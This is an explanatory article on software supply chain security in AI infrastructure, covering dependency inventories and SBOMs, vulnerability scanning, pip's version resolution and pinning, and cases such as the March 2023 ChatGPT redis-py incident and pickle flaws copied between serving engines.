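# Dependency Inventories, Vulnerability Scanning and Internal Forks in AI Infrastructure Security

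## Software libraries in AI infrastructure and how they fail

Software supply chain security is the branch of computer security that deals with code an organisation runs but did not write. AI companies depend on a great deal of such code. Programmers publish reusable code as libraries that other programmers build on, so a flaw in one library can affect every system that contains it. Three practices help defend against such flaws. A dependency inventory lists every software component in a system, with its version and origin. A vulnerability scanner compares those components with published records of known flaws. An internal fork is a copy of someone else's library that an organisation changes and maintains for its own use.

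### The layers beneath a deployed model

A trained language model is stored as files of numbers, called weights, which other software has to load and compute with. The lowest layer of that software is an operating system, usually Linux, which manages memory, files and the network. A driver lets the operating system send work to graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic. Numerical libraries, such as NVIDIA's cuBLAS for multiplying matrices, sit above the driver. A framework such as PyTorch sits above those libraries and lets researchers describe a neural network in Python without writing GPU code. A serving engine such as vLLM loads the trained model, groups requests from many users to keep the GPUs busy, and sends back text.

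Users rarely connect to the serving engine directly. Their requests first go through a gateway such as LiteLLM, which checks who is calling and routes each request to a model, often at one of several outside providers. Agent tools are libraries that let a model run code, search files or call other services. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), an industry guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, also lists input and output filters, databases for retrieving documents, load balancers, and caches, which keep recent results in fast memory. Each of these components depends on other libraries.

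### Packages, dependencies and forks

Suppose a company writes a chat service in Python and uses Redis, a database that keeps its contents in memory for speed, to record who has logged in. Instead of writing their own code to connect to Redis, its programmers install redis-py, a library whose maintainers publish it under the name "redis". A package is a unit of software that someone publishes under a name and version number for others to install, and a registry is a public server from which people download packages. Python's main registry is PyPI.

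The service's list of requirements names "redis", which makes it a direct dependency. Suppose the list also names a package for drawing usage charts, and that package needs another one for handling dates. The date package is a transitive dependency because it is on the server only to meet the needs of another dependency. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), shows how long such chains can be: Log4j, a logging library for Java, turned up as many as twelve layers down in other software. Whenever a programmer changes the service, an automated system called the build pipeline, which many engineers call CI/CD, downloads all these packages, runs the tests and publishes the result.

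A vulnerability is a flaw that can expose data, let an outsider take control or stop a system from working. A CVE is a public identifier for one known vulnerability, and an advisory is a published record of the package versions a vulnerability affects. The redis-py project is the upstream of every copy of its code. If the company copies the redis-py source, edits it and installs the edited version, it has made a fork. A fork can range from a one-line patch to a separate product.

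### What an attacker gains

A Python package normally runs with the same permissions as the program that imports it, so a date library inside a gateway can read whatever the gateway can read. An obscure utility can therefore matter as much as a famous framework. On a serving machine, an attacker may want the model weights, which are expensive to produce and easy to copy. A gateway holds keys to model providers and cloud accounts, which a thief can use to spend money or enter other systems. Prompts and customer records also pass through the gateway's memory.

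The hardware is also valuable to attackers. According to *ShadowMQ*, a report by the company Oligo Security on flaws in serving engines, an attacker who breaks into a single node could steal model data and secrets, move into other internal systems, or mine cryptocurrency on the victim's GPUs.

### An honest mistake, a malicious release and a copied flaw

An accidental flaw is a mistake that a library's real maintainers published in good faith. The standard example is Log4Shell, a vulnerability found in Log4j in 2021. Strangers could exploit a feature with an innocent purpose to run code on a server by typing a short string into a web form. The remedy is to install a corrected version, preferably quickly.

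A malicious release is a package version that an attacker has published with harmful code in it. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) describe how attackers exploited a flaw to publish versions of Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, that installed hidden cryptocurrency miners. Developers noticed a discrepancy in the package on PyPI and questioned its integrity in a public thread that grew to more than 150 interactions. Although updating promptly is the remedy for accidental flaws, anyone who did so while those versions were on PyPI got the miner.

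Chaudhuri and colleagues, following the Google engineer Russ Cox, distinguish attacks, in which someone deliberately alters software before delivery, from vulnerabilities, which are often unintentional flaws. Flaws can also spread when programmers copy code by hand from one project into another. In 2024 Oligo's researchers found that Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building on its models, received network messages through the messaging library ZeroMQ and unpacked them with pickle, a Python format that can execute code during unpacking. The connections required no authentication, so anyone who could reach one could run programs on the machine. Meta replaced pickle with the plain data format JSON in October 2024. Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, the serving engine SGLang and Modular's Max Server.

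The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) traced all the bugs back to Meta's framework. Oligo's published evidence of copying is strongest for the later projects. The vulnerable SGLang file began with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo showed that NVIDIA's code closely resembled Meta's, but published no comparable evidence that it was copied.

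Each project had to repair its own copy of the vulnerable code. vLLM, TensorRT-LLM and Max Server each addressed the problem in May or June 2025, under separate CVEs and by different methods. When Oligo published its report that November, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Sarathi-Serve, a research engine from Microsoft, was still vulnerable. A package inventory lists SGLang but not the vLLM code copied into it, so a scanner that looks up package names finds no match for an advisory against vLLM. An organisation that maintains an internal fork can miss an upstream repair in the same way.

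### The ChatGPT incident of 20 March 2023

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline on 20 March 2023 because some users could see the titles of other people's conversations. An accidental flaw in redis-py exposed the titles without any attacker's involvement. The mechanism is known from OpenAI's own account, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*.

OpenAI cached user information in Redis to avoid querying its main database for every request. The redis-py library kept a shared pool of open connections to Redis and reused each one after a request finished. Replies on a connection arrive in the order the requests were sent, and redis-py matches them to requests by that order alone. Suppose the server requests Ana's account details, then cancels the request after sending it but before reading the reply. Closing the connection would have been safe, but redis-py returned it to the pool with Ana's reply unread. The next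 request on that connection, for Ben's details, then received Ana's, and Ben's reply was left for the request after that.

The stray reply was usually of the wrong type, so the user got an error. When the type happened to match, the page showed another user's data without an error. The fault had been rare until 1 a.m. Pacific time that Monday, when OpenAI changed its server and accidentally caused a spike in cancelled requests.

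OpenAI estimated that 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window may have had payment details exposed. Another user might have seen a subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card type, last four card digits and expiry date, but not the full card number. The company believed that other users actually saw the data of extremely few subscribers, because the viewer had to open a misdirected subscription email or visit the "Manage my subscription" page during those hours. It could not rule out earlier cases. The first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in another user's history.

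Regulators faulted OpenAI mainly for its reporting. South Korea's privacy commission counted 687 affected users in the country and found insufficient grounds to conclude that OpenAI had neglected its safeguards, according to Asia IP's *South Korea's PIPC imposes administrative sanctions on OpenAI*. It fined OpenAI 3.6 million won for failing to notify the authorities within 24 hours, The Korea Times (2024) reported. Italy's data protection authority also objected to a failure to notify, but a court in Rome annulled its order in March 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, without examining the substance, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026).

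### Earlier reports and later repairs

The flaw had no CVE on 20 March, but it had already been reported. selfboot.cn (2023) traces it to a 2022 change that narrowed the set of errors after which redis-py closed a connection. Since version 3.8, Python has put cancellations in a class outside ordinary errors, so after the change a cancelled request no longer closed its connection. By mid-December 2022, the project's public bug tracker held two reports of the consequences, *BaseException at I/O corrupts Connection* and *Connection task cancel doesn't clean up and hangs*. In the second, tobymao (2022) found that reversing the change fixed the problem. In February, merunes-goldman (2023), in *[Bug] Aioredis cancellation of blocking operations stucks next operations*, reported it again for commands that wait for data.

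The clearest warning came on Friday 17 March, three days before the incident. GitHub user drago-balto (2023) showed in *Off by 1* that any command could trigger the fault, and posted a short script to prove it. The script stored two values, cancelled a request for the first and then requested the second, but redis-py returned the first. drago-balto also proposed a fix of a few lines that would close the connection whenever a request was cancelled.

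OpenAI sent the maintainers a patch as soon as it had identified the bug, and praised them for their speed. The public repair, however, took three releases. Version 4.5.3 protected only pipelines, which are batches of commands. selfboot.cn found that the test for this fix waited a second before cancelling, by which time the reply had already arrived, so the test passed without checking for the bug. In *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open, in unsafe state*, drago-balto used a more reliable script to show that ordinary commands were still vulnerable. Version 4.5.4 stopped the leak by shielding every command from cancellation, but another contributor objected that programs could now freeze. Version 4.5.5 removed the shield and closed the connection instead, much as drago-balto had first proposed.

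OpenAI also wrote that the bug appeared only in the redis-py client for Redis Cluster, which spreads data over several machines. Scripts by drago-balto reproduced it with the ordinary client, so the bug was not limited to ChatGPT's set-up.

### What an inventory, a scanner and a fork could have done

A scanner would have found nothing on 20 March because it had no advisory to match. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published its record, *CVE-2023-28858* (2023), on 26 March, partly in response to the reports about ChatGPT. It added the affected version numbers and a severity score only on 5 April. The score was 3.7 out of 10, which OSV's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, labels "Low". A team that handled its alerts in order of severity would have left this one near the bottom. Scanning was more useful for the faulty fix. A separate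 advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2023-46* (2023), lists 4.5.3 as still vulnerable, so a scanner could warn people who had already upgraded.

An inventory could not have revealed the flaw either. It would have helped once the flaw was public, when every operator of a Python service needed to know whether the service included redis-py and at which version. The answer was not always obvious. The developers of one project noted that they did not use Redis and had the library only because another package, katsdptelstate, required it.

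In principle, an inventory could also serve as a list of bug trackers to watch. Nguyen and colleagues found that developers often discuss security problems in public before anyone submits them to a vulnerability database, and they cite delays of up to 392 days. But only about 1% of the discussions they collected contained a security keyword such as "vulnerability", "security" or "CVE", while a trained classifier marked 14% as security-related. The 17 March report by drago-balto contained none of their keywords. A person might be able to follow the trackers of ten critical libraries, but could hardly follow several thousand.

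A recent internal fork of redis-py would have had the same flaw. However, its maintainers would have had a reason to read upstream bug reports, and could have applied drago-balto's few-line patch over the weekend without waiting for a release. That was possible but not likely, since the upstream maintainers had the same report and the first fix they shipped did not work. An old fork might have avoided the flaw simply because of its age. drago-balto could not trigger the fault with three releases from the 4.3 series on Python 3.6, and attributed this to older code that still closed the connection after any interruption.

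After the incident, OpenAI added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. This was the most direct protection, and it is separate from dependency inventories, vulnerability scanning and internal forks. It can catch a misdirected reply whichever library caused it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends similar validation for caches of prompts and answers, where one customer could otherwise see another's entry.

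## Dependency inventories

The first fix for redis-py, version 4.5.3, was incomplete, so teams that had upgraded quickly soon had to find every system on which they had installed it. A dependency inventory should make that possible within minutes. It should show which services and machines run a given version of a package, and who can change them. Speed matters most after a malicious release, because harmful code can copy a machine's passwords and keys as soon as it runs, long before anyone could search a few hundred servers by hand.

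Most companies already keep records that contain part of a dependency inventory. A requirements file lists the packages that one project's programmers asked for. Its line for redis may read "4.5 or later", which doesn't identify the version installed on a particular server. A lock file pins every direct and transitive dependency to an exact version, but it specifies what an installer should fetch next time, and a server that nobody has updated since January still runs January's packages. An asset register lists machines, cloud accounts and applications with their owners, but usually doesn't list the packages inside each application.

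An inventory connects these records. It lists the packages and versions in every build the company deploys, and links each build to the machines running it. If build 812 of the chat service contains a faulty version of redis, 4.5.3, and runs on forty machines, one search for that version should find all forty. Without the link to machines, an engineer learns that someone once packaged the faulty version, but not whether it is in use.

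### The fields of an SBOM

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a dependency inventory in a standard machine-readable format. Each SBOM usually describes one piece of software, so a company needs a searchable collection of them. The table shows an entry for the chat service's copy of redis-py, with the name of each field in the two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX.

| Field | Example | CycloneDX | SPDX 2.3 |
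|---|---|---|---|
| Name | redis | name | name |
| Version | 4.5.3 | version | versionInfo |
| Supplier | Redis Inc. | supplier | supplier |
| Package URL | pkg:pypi/redis@4.5.3 | purl | externalRefs |
| Hash | SHA-256, followed by 64 characters | hashes | checksums |
| Dependency relation | chat-service depends on redis | dependencies | relationships |

The package URL, which combines the registry, name and version in one string, is the most useful field for matching an entry with advisories. The registry matters because npm, the JavaScript registry, also has a package called redis, with different code. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, so it changes if an attacker replaces the file but keeps its name and version number. The dependency relation shows why a package is present.

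All of these fields appear in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in July 2026 with 17 partner agencies. The guidance renames the supplier field "producer" because people disagreed over whether a supplier was a component's author or its distributor. The field is often empty. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) examined 10,000 SBOMs from GitHub and found that none named a supplier for any direct dependency.

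SPDX and CycloneDX began with different purposes. According to *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026), SPDX appeared in 2011, when companies mainly wanted to track the licences of the code they reused. OWASP, a software security non-profit, released CycloneDX in 2018 to help people find vulnerable components. Both are now international standards. SPDX can describe individual files and snippets of code, while CycloneDX has a separate category for outside services, such as a model provider that a gateway calls over the internet.

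Both CycloneDX and SPDX can hold everything in the table, and CISA advises organisations to accept both. The version can cause more trouble than the choice of format. In its technical guideline, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, BSI (2025), accepts CycloneDX from version 1.6 and SPDX from version 3.0.1. The GitHub files that Bhuiyan and colleagues collected were in SPDX 2.3, so a company would have to convert them to meet the German guideline.

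### Manifests, machines and running processes

The simplest way to make an inventory is to read a project's manifest, the file where programmers list its dependencies, such as Python's requirements file. This needs only the source code, but a manifest often omits exact versions and normally omits transitive dependencies. It may also name packages that are not installed on the server. *The Impact of SBOM Generators on Vulnerability Assessment in Python* (2024) attributes many false alarms to mismatches between the files that list dependencies and the files that programmers install from. Of 983 errors in vulnerability scans based on inventories from the tool cdxgen, 978 were false alarms.

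Lock files are a much better source for dependency inventories. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) tested two popular generators, Syft and Trivy, on 65 Python lock files with 1,997 dependencies in total. Both tools listed every dependency and no extras. The paper checked the results against the same lock files, so the test shows that the tools read lock files accurately, but not that the packages installed on any server matched its lock file. Many Python projects also have no lock file.

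An engineer can also list the software installed on a machine. The command `pip freeze` prints the Python packages in an environment with their exact versions, including any that a colleague added by hand. It leaves out the operating system's libraries, programs written in other languages, and compiled code bundled inside Python packages.

Many AI services run from container images, files that bundle a program with its libraries and much of an operating system. A generator can open an image and read both the Linux and Python package records, so the same search covers a system encryption library and redis-py. It can miss a program that a build script copied into the image without a package manager, and it misses whatever the service downloads after it starts, such as a plugin or model weights. An image in storage also may not be running anywhere.

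Running processes give the most direct evidence of what is in use. Linux keeps a list of the files each process has mapped into memory, which shows the compiled libraries a program has loaded. Ordinary Python files rarely appear on the list because the Python interpreter reads them and then closes them, so a monitoring tool has to get that information from the interpreter. Code that has not loaded yet is also missing. For example, a library that a serving engine uses only for images will not appear until someone sends an image.

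Container images are probably the best starting point for an AI operator's inventory, since they hold exact versions of operating system packages as well as Python packages. The operator can then compare the inventory with running machines to find software that was installed another way. CISA's guidance asks SBOM authors to record whether they made the list before, during or after the build, which helps readers judge what may be missing.

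Collecting more detail can create a security risk, because some generators run a package manager or the project's set-up script to work out which versions a manifest resolves to, and that code may be hostile. *Poking Around in the Dark* (Reichmann, Krane and colleagues, 2026) reports that cdxgen received a CVE for this behaviour. Generators often run in build pipelines, which hold the keys for publishing software, so a company should run them on untrusted code only in an isolated environment.

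### How far generators disagree

Bhuiyan and colleagues tested four SBOM generators on 200 popular Python projects. For each project, they installed the dependencies into an empty environment and used "pip freeze" to list the installed packages. They then compared this list with the SBOM that each tool produced from the project's repository. The figures are averages over the projects.

| Generator | Listed packages that were installed | Installed packages that the tool listed | Correct versions among matches |
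|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 44.4% | 66.4% | 69.8% |
| GitHub | 33.7% | 57.3% | 21.6% |
| Syft | 13.2% | 34.1% | 31.0% |
| Trivy | 20.3% | 32.3% | 27.4% |

Even the best tool missed a third of the installed packages on average, and Syft and Trivy missed about two thirds. GitHub's tool listed the most components per Python project in an earlier part of the study, which made it seem the most thorough, but many of those components did not match anything installed.

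The missing packages are harder to excuse than the other errors. The study counted a version range as wrong even when it accurately copied the manifest. It also treated the versions from one fresh installation as correct, although installing the same project a month later could bring in newer ones. Some of the surplus packages may come from files for testing or documentation, and a security team might want to know about those packages.

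Much of the problem arises because Python programmers often don't specify package versions. Bhuiyan and colleagues examined 9,575 Python entries that had no version in GitHub's SBOMs, and in 62% of cases the requirements file named the package without a version. GitHub's tool then omits all the transitive dependencies that such a package brings in. On 200 JavaScript projects with lock files, the same tool found 86.7% of packages and gave the right version for 90.4% of its matches.

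Even with lock files, Trivy found only 26.5% of packages in those JavaScript projects and Syft 40.0%. One likely reason is that lock files include packages that only developers need, which a tool may leave out on purpose. Reichmann and colleagues found many such disagreements about what an inventory should include. The makers of cdxgen, for example, exclude Python's own installation tools, pip and setuptools. Someone who doesn't find setuptools in a cdxgen inventory therefore cannot tell whether it is installed.

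For their experiment, the researchers planted packages of their own in small projects, so they knew the right answers. They ran five generators on 45 tests in six languages. The tools did well with packages installed by a package manager, although by default Syft and Trivy listed Python packages only if the project had pinned them. No tool detected source files copied in by hand, and such copying is how the pickle flaw spread between serving engines. CISA recommends listing copied code as if it were a local fork, but a person has to know about the copying and write the entry.

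Inventories can also differ between versions of the same tool. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, ran six generators on 3,287 projects in C/C++, Java and Python. Agreement between tools on which packages were present averaged between 8% and 13%, depending on the language. When the researchers repeated the test a year later with new versions of the tools, the gaps between tools remained, and a tool's output often differed from its earlier output. Upgrading the generator can therefore change a company's inventory even when its software has stayed the same. CISA's new fields for the tool's name and version make such changes easier to explain.

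These results matter most when a search finds nothing. CISA's guidance says that if an SBOM does not list a vulnerable component, its recipient should be able to conclude that the vulnerability does not affect them. It also says recipients can now expect accurate data because tools have improved. The study by Bhuiyan and colleagues, from the same month, contradicts that for Python SBOMs made from source repositories. A match is a good reason to investigate, but the lack of one is weak evidence of safety unless the inventory came from a lock file or a finished image that the company has checked.

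### The libraries inside a PyTorch wheel

An accurate list of installed Python packages can still leave out a good deal of code. Most Python packages are distributed as wheels, which are zip archives containing the package's files, often compiled for one kind of machine, and a metadata folder. The traditional metadata gives the package's name, its version and the other Python packages it needs, but has no field for outside libraries that the publisher compiled into the archive.

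PyTorch is hard to inventory. An inventory made with "pip freeze" has one line for "torch" and one for each Python package it requires, but the Linux wheel also contains large libraries compiled from PyTorch's own code and dozens of outside projects. These projects include oneDNN, a library of neural-network operations that Intel started, and XNNPACK, Google's library for running neural networks on ordinary processors. Much of this code ends up inside PyTorch's own library files, without a separate file or version record. The wheel also includes its own copy of libgomp, a GNU library that divides work among processor cores, so updating the operating system's libgomp does not update PyTorch's copy.

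PyTorch's standard Linux wheels on PyPI list cuBLAS and related NVIDIA libraries as separate packages, so an ordinary inventory includes them. Some builds from PyTorch's own download server have packed the same libraries inside the wheel. Two machines can therefore run the same PyTorch release with the same NVIDIA code, but only one machine's inventory will list the NVIDIA libraries.

A dependency inventory can miss libraries bundled inside other packages. In September 2023, Google fixed a serious flaw in libwebp, an image-decoding library. Pillow, the most widely used imaging package for Python, included its own copy of libwebp, so its maintainers had to release version 10.0.1 to replace it. A search for libwebp in a list of Python packages would have found nothing, even though a malicious image could have triggered the flaw through Pillow.

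The experiment by Reichmann and colleagues suggests that generators handle such code badly. None of the five tools recognised a call from another language into the standard C library, and none found a library that the researchers had linked into a Rust or C program. But the researchers deleted the compiled programs before running the generators, so the result applies to scans of source code and is weaker evidence about scans of a finished wheel. Syft and cdxgen can examine compiled C files and may recognise what is inside.

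A publisher knows more about a wheel's contents than any tool can recover afterwards. Python Enhancement Proposal 770 (PEP 770), which the Python packaging community accepted in April 2025, lets publishers share that knowledge by reserving a folder called "sboms" in the wheel's metadata for one or more SBOM files that describe the bundled code. The installer copies the folder with the rest of the metadata, so an SBOM generator can read it on the machine or in a container image.

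PEP 770 is voluntary, and adoption depends largely on build tools. Many projects use auditwheel to copy outside libraries into their Linux wheels, and recent versions of auditwheel can write an SBOM for the files they copy. This covers a library like libgomp when auditwheel copies it, but not oneDNN, which PyTorch's developers compile into their own files. PyTorch's build system would have to supply that entry. Wheels built before PEP 770 have no SBOM folder. In the meantime, an operator can take the list of outside projects from PyTorch's source code for the release in question and attach it to the company's own SBOM.

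### Models and datasets

An ordinary SBOM covers the software around a model but records little about the model itself. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which includes CISA, published minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI" that supplement the general SBOM elements. CISA's July guidance refers readers to the G7 text and adds no AI fields of its own.

The G7 text has seven groups of fields, which cover the SBOM document itself, the system as a whole, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. A model's entry includes its name, version, producer, licence and a hash of its weights. It also gives the model's lineage, meaning any earlier model that developers fine-tuned or distilled to make it. If researchers find a hidden backdoor in a public model, a company with this information can search for every service that uses the model or a descendant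 of it, just as it would search for every service that runs a particular version of a package.

For datasets, the main addition is provenance. The entry records who created the data, where they got it, how they cleaned and labelled it, and how they generated any synthetic part. A hash identifies the exact file. These fields would help a developer find which models were trained on a dataset that later proved to be poisoned.

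A hash of the weights can reveal that someone replaced the file after its producer published it. It can't reveal that an attacker corrupted the training data beforehand, because the harmful model's hash is still valid. A list of components can help people trace an attack on the training data or the model once they suspect it, but detecting one takes separate tests of both. The page on the AI profile of SPDX, which extends that format to AI systems, therefore overstates the case when it says an AI SBOM would quickly identify such attacks.

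Many of the G7 fields are also hard to search. The suggested entry for training methods and data use is a link to documentation such as a model card, a developer's written summary of a model, and a program cannot reliably compare thousands of linked pages. The fields for names, versions, hashes and lineage are more precise, so an operator who wants quick answers should fill those in first. The G7 text creates no legal duties, and France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects it to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

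### Legal requirements in Europe and the United States

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires SBOMs for many products. It applies to hardware and software on the EU market that connect to a device or network, including AI applications installed on a computer. It mostly does not cover chatbots available only through a website, but it does cover cloud services that an installed product needs in order to work.

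The act entered into force in December 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers must then keep an SBOM in a common machine-readable format as part of the product's technical documentation and show it to the authorities on request, though they do not have to publish it.

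The legal minimum covers only top-level dependencies, while CISA's guidance asks for transitive ones as well. For the project that depended on redis-py only through katsdptelstate, a top-level SBOM would have listed katsdptelstate and left out redis-py. A company could therefore comply with the act and still be unable to find a vulnerable package.

US federal rules are looser. President Biden's Executive Order 14028 of May 2021 called for software security guidance that would include giving buyers an SBOM. A 2022 White House memorandum then required suppliers to attest that they followed secure practices, but let each agency decide whether to ask for an SBOM. Zhang and colleagues describe the order as mandating SBOMs for software sold to federal agencies, which is stricter than what the memorandum required. The Office of Management and Budget withdrew the memorandum in January 2026. Agencies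 may still require SBOMs in their contracts, but no general rule obliges them to. CISA's July guidance states that it creates no new requirements.

### Compliance and actual use

Critics object that companies produce SBOMs to satisfy customers or regulators and then never look at them, and there is some evidence for this. Wang and colleagues cite a Linux Foundation survey in which 90% of 341 organisations were implementing or planning an SBOM strategy, but this figure doesn't measure whether they use the SBOMs. Bhuiyan and colleagues summarise interviews and a survey by other researchers, who found limited adoption and poor tools for reading SBOMs.

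A compliance check may also pass a useless file. When Reichmann and colleagues tested generators on a project the tools could not analyse, most still produced an SBOM, in some cases with no components. One argument for this general approach, given in a comment in cdxgen's source code, is "Some SBOM is better than no SBOM". That may be true for an engineer who knows the list is incomplete, but an auditor who checks only that the file exists and has the right format could mistake an empty list for a clean one. The generator ORT instead stopped with an error when it could not find a lock file it expected, which is less convenient but harder to misread.

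The reply is that these failures come from how inventories are used. The G7 text says that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient and that organisations must connect it to vulnerability scanners and other security tools. An AI company that inventories its own systems also has a different incentive from a supplier that sends a file to a customer, because its own engineers will need the inventory during an incident. They can test it beforehand by picking a package from a running server, asking a colleague to find every copy in the inventory, and noting how long the search takes and which machines it misses.

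CISA claims that SBOMs significantly improve response times, but gives no measurements. The case for inventories rests more on how organizations without them struggled to respond to Log4Shell. Reichmann and colleagues point out that a corrected version of Log4j was available within weeks, but finding and updating all the affected products proved much harder. A US government review board thought the flaw could persist for "a decade or longer".

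## Transitive dependencies and version pinning

An inventory lists the package versions a company has installed, most of which were chosen by an installer. Programmers name a handful of packages, and the installer selects the rest from what is available in the registry that day.

### How pip chooses versions

To install a package, Python's standard installer, pip, has to find a version of that package and of everything it needs, a search called dependency resolution. An environment can hold only one version of each package, so if several packages need redis, for example, pip has to find one version of redis that meets all their requirements.

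PyPA's *More on Dependency Resolution*, a guide from the volunteers who maintain pip, describes how pip searches for the packages to install. pip starts with the named packages and any limits on their versions. Its finder gets the available versions from the registry, discards those that don't suit the machine, and ranks the rest from newest to oldest. The resolver takes the highest-ranked version and reads its list of dependencies. pip adds these to the packages it still has to find and repeats the process until none remain. It then downloads any files it still lacks and installs everything.

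pip reads a version's dependencies only when it considers that version, so it never has the whole graph in advance. It may choose version 3 of a library and only later reach a package that accepts nothing above version 2. It then backtracks, which means discarding the earlier choice and trying an older version. To avoid wasted work, pip deals early with packages that have an exact version or an upper limit. Even so, the search can be long. In a made-up example in PyPA's *Dependency Resolution*, pip downloads eleven versions of a package called "cup" while looking for one that is compatible with "spoon".

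Backtracking can also be a security problem, for the same reason as SBOM generators that run a project's set-up script. When a package is available only as source code, pip has to build it to find its dependencies, so a version's code can run on a machine even if pip then rejects that version. PyPA's *Secure installs* recommends an option that makes pip accept only wheels, which don't need to be built.

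### The same command on two days

Suppose the chat service's requirements file pins two packages, `gateway` 2.0 and `charts` 3.1. (All the packages here are invented.) `gateway` depends on `web` 1.4 or later and any version of `tokens`. `tokens` depends on `web` and `rules`, and `charts` depends on `dates`.

On Monday, pip takes gateway and charts at their pinned versions, then takes the newest versions of dates (2.3) and web (2.0). Next it reaches tokens 1.8, which works only with web below 2.0, so it goes back and replaces web 2.0 with 1.5, the newest version that both gateway and tokens allow. Finally, it adds rules.

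On Wednesday the maintainers of tokens publish version 1.9, which also works with web 2.0. On Thursday an engineer rebuilds the service from the same requirements file.

| Package | Needed by | Accepted versions | Monday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gateway | chat service | exactly 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| charts | chat service | exactly 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| dates | charts | 2.0 or later | 2.3 | 2.3 |
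| tokens | gateway | any | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| web | gateway and tokens | 1.4 or later, and below 2.0 with tokens 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| rules | tokens | 0.9 or later | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Two packages changed, although nobody had edited the requirements file and only one of them had a new release. Version 2.0 of web had been public all week, and only the limit in tokens 1.8 had kept it out of the build. If tokens 1.9 had been a malicious release, Thursday's build would have installed it. The pins on gateway and charts would not have prevented this, because they don't apply to tokens.

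### Why depth matters

In this example, two named packages brought in four others, and real projects often bring in more. Willison (2026) asked pip to lock two packages, Datasette and LLM, and got a file of 519 lines, though each package takes up several lines.

Suppose each package has a 0.1% chance of a malicious release in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* packages has a malicious release is then 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is about 1.2% for 12 packages and about 13.9% for 150. A team that lists 12 packages but installs 150 would miss most of its risk if it reviewed only the 12.

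The 0.1% figure is illustrative, and the packages are not independent. One person or company often publishes several packages, so a single stolen password can compromise all of them. Suppose the 150 packages come from 30 publishers with five packages each, and a thief who breaks into a publisher's account always corrupts all five. If each account has a 0.1% chance of a break-in, each package still has a 0.1% chance of a malicious release. But the chance of at least one incident falls to about 3%, and each incident affects five packages instead of one.

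The chance of compromise also differs from package to package, because attackers prefer packages that sit on many servers or handle valuable keys to obscure ones. Keys stolen in one attack may let the thief publish a malicious version of another package. The formula shows why a longer list is riskier, but it can't give a company a realistic estimate.

### The dependency graph of language-model software

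Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*, mapped how packages for language models depend on one another. They found 54,393 packages by searching PyPI and npm for keywords, then used DeepSeek-V3 and manual review to select 13,486 related to language models. They recorded 28,704 dependencies between these packages.

The dependency graph divides into 2,571 trees. Each tree starts from a package that depends on nothing else in the graph, and contains everything that depends on it, directly or indirectly. About 72% of the trees have fewer than five packages, but the largest has 5,205. Most chains are short, with an average depth of 1.59 and a maximum of nine. A few packages have very many direct dependents: 1,891 for OpenAI's client library, 1,864 for the data-analysis library pandas, and 1,043 for transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models.

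A real application's dependency chains are probably longer, because the researchers removed packages they judged to be general-purpose tools. A date library several layers down, for example, would usually be missing from their graph.

To study how flaws spread, Hu and colleagues matched the graph with 180 known vulnerabilities and counted the affected packages at each layer of dependency.

| Layer | Average packages affected | Median | Maximum |
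|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 3 | 59 |
| 2 | 142.1 | 5 | 1,043 |
| 3 | 237.8 | 31 | 580 |
| 4 | 54.1 | 82 | 82 |
| 5 | 13 | 17 | 17 |

The researchers emphasise the averages, which peak at the third layer. The medians are much lower in the first three layers, because a few flaws in hubs account for most of the spread. One such flaw, CVE-2023-6730, affected how the transformers library unpacked data before version 4.36.0 and, by the researchers' count, reached 1,336 packages.

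The layer numbers are hard to interpret. The paper puts only 16 of those 1,336 packages in the first layer, but it also reports 1,043 direct dependents for transformers. The largest count in the second layer is also 1,043, so that layer may contain the direct dependents. If so, less of the spread is hidden from programmers than the table suggests.

The counts probably also overstate the danger. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a flaw in a dependency matters only if the application uses the vulnerable code. Many dependents would also get the fixed version of transformers in a fresh installation, because pip prefers the newest version. The finding that dependence is concentrated is stronger. A malicious release of one hub could reach a large share of language-model software, so an operator with limited time should check the hubs first.

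### Ranges, pins, lock files and hashes

Programmers can restrict an installer's choices to different degrees.

| Method | What it stops | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Version range, such as redis 4.5 or later | Versions outside the range | Any new release inside the range |
| Exact pins on direct dependencies | New versions of the named packages | New versions of transitive dependencies |
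| Lock file without hashes | New versions of every package | A different file with the same name and version |
| Hash-checked lock file | Any file that differs from the recorded one | Flaws or harmful code already in the recorded file |

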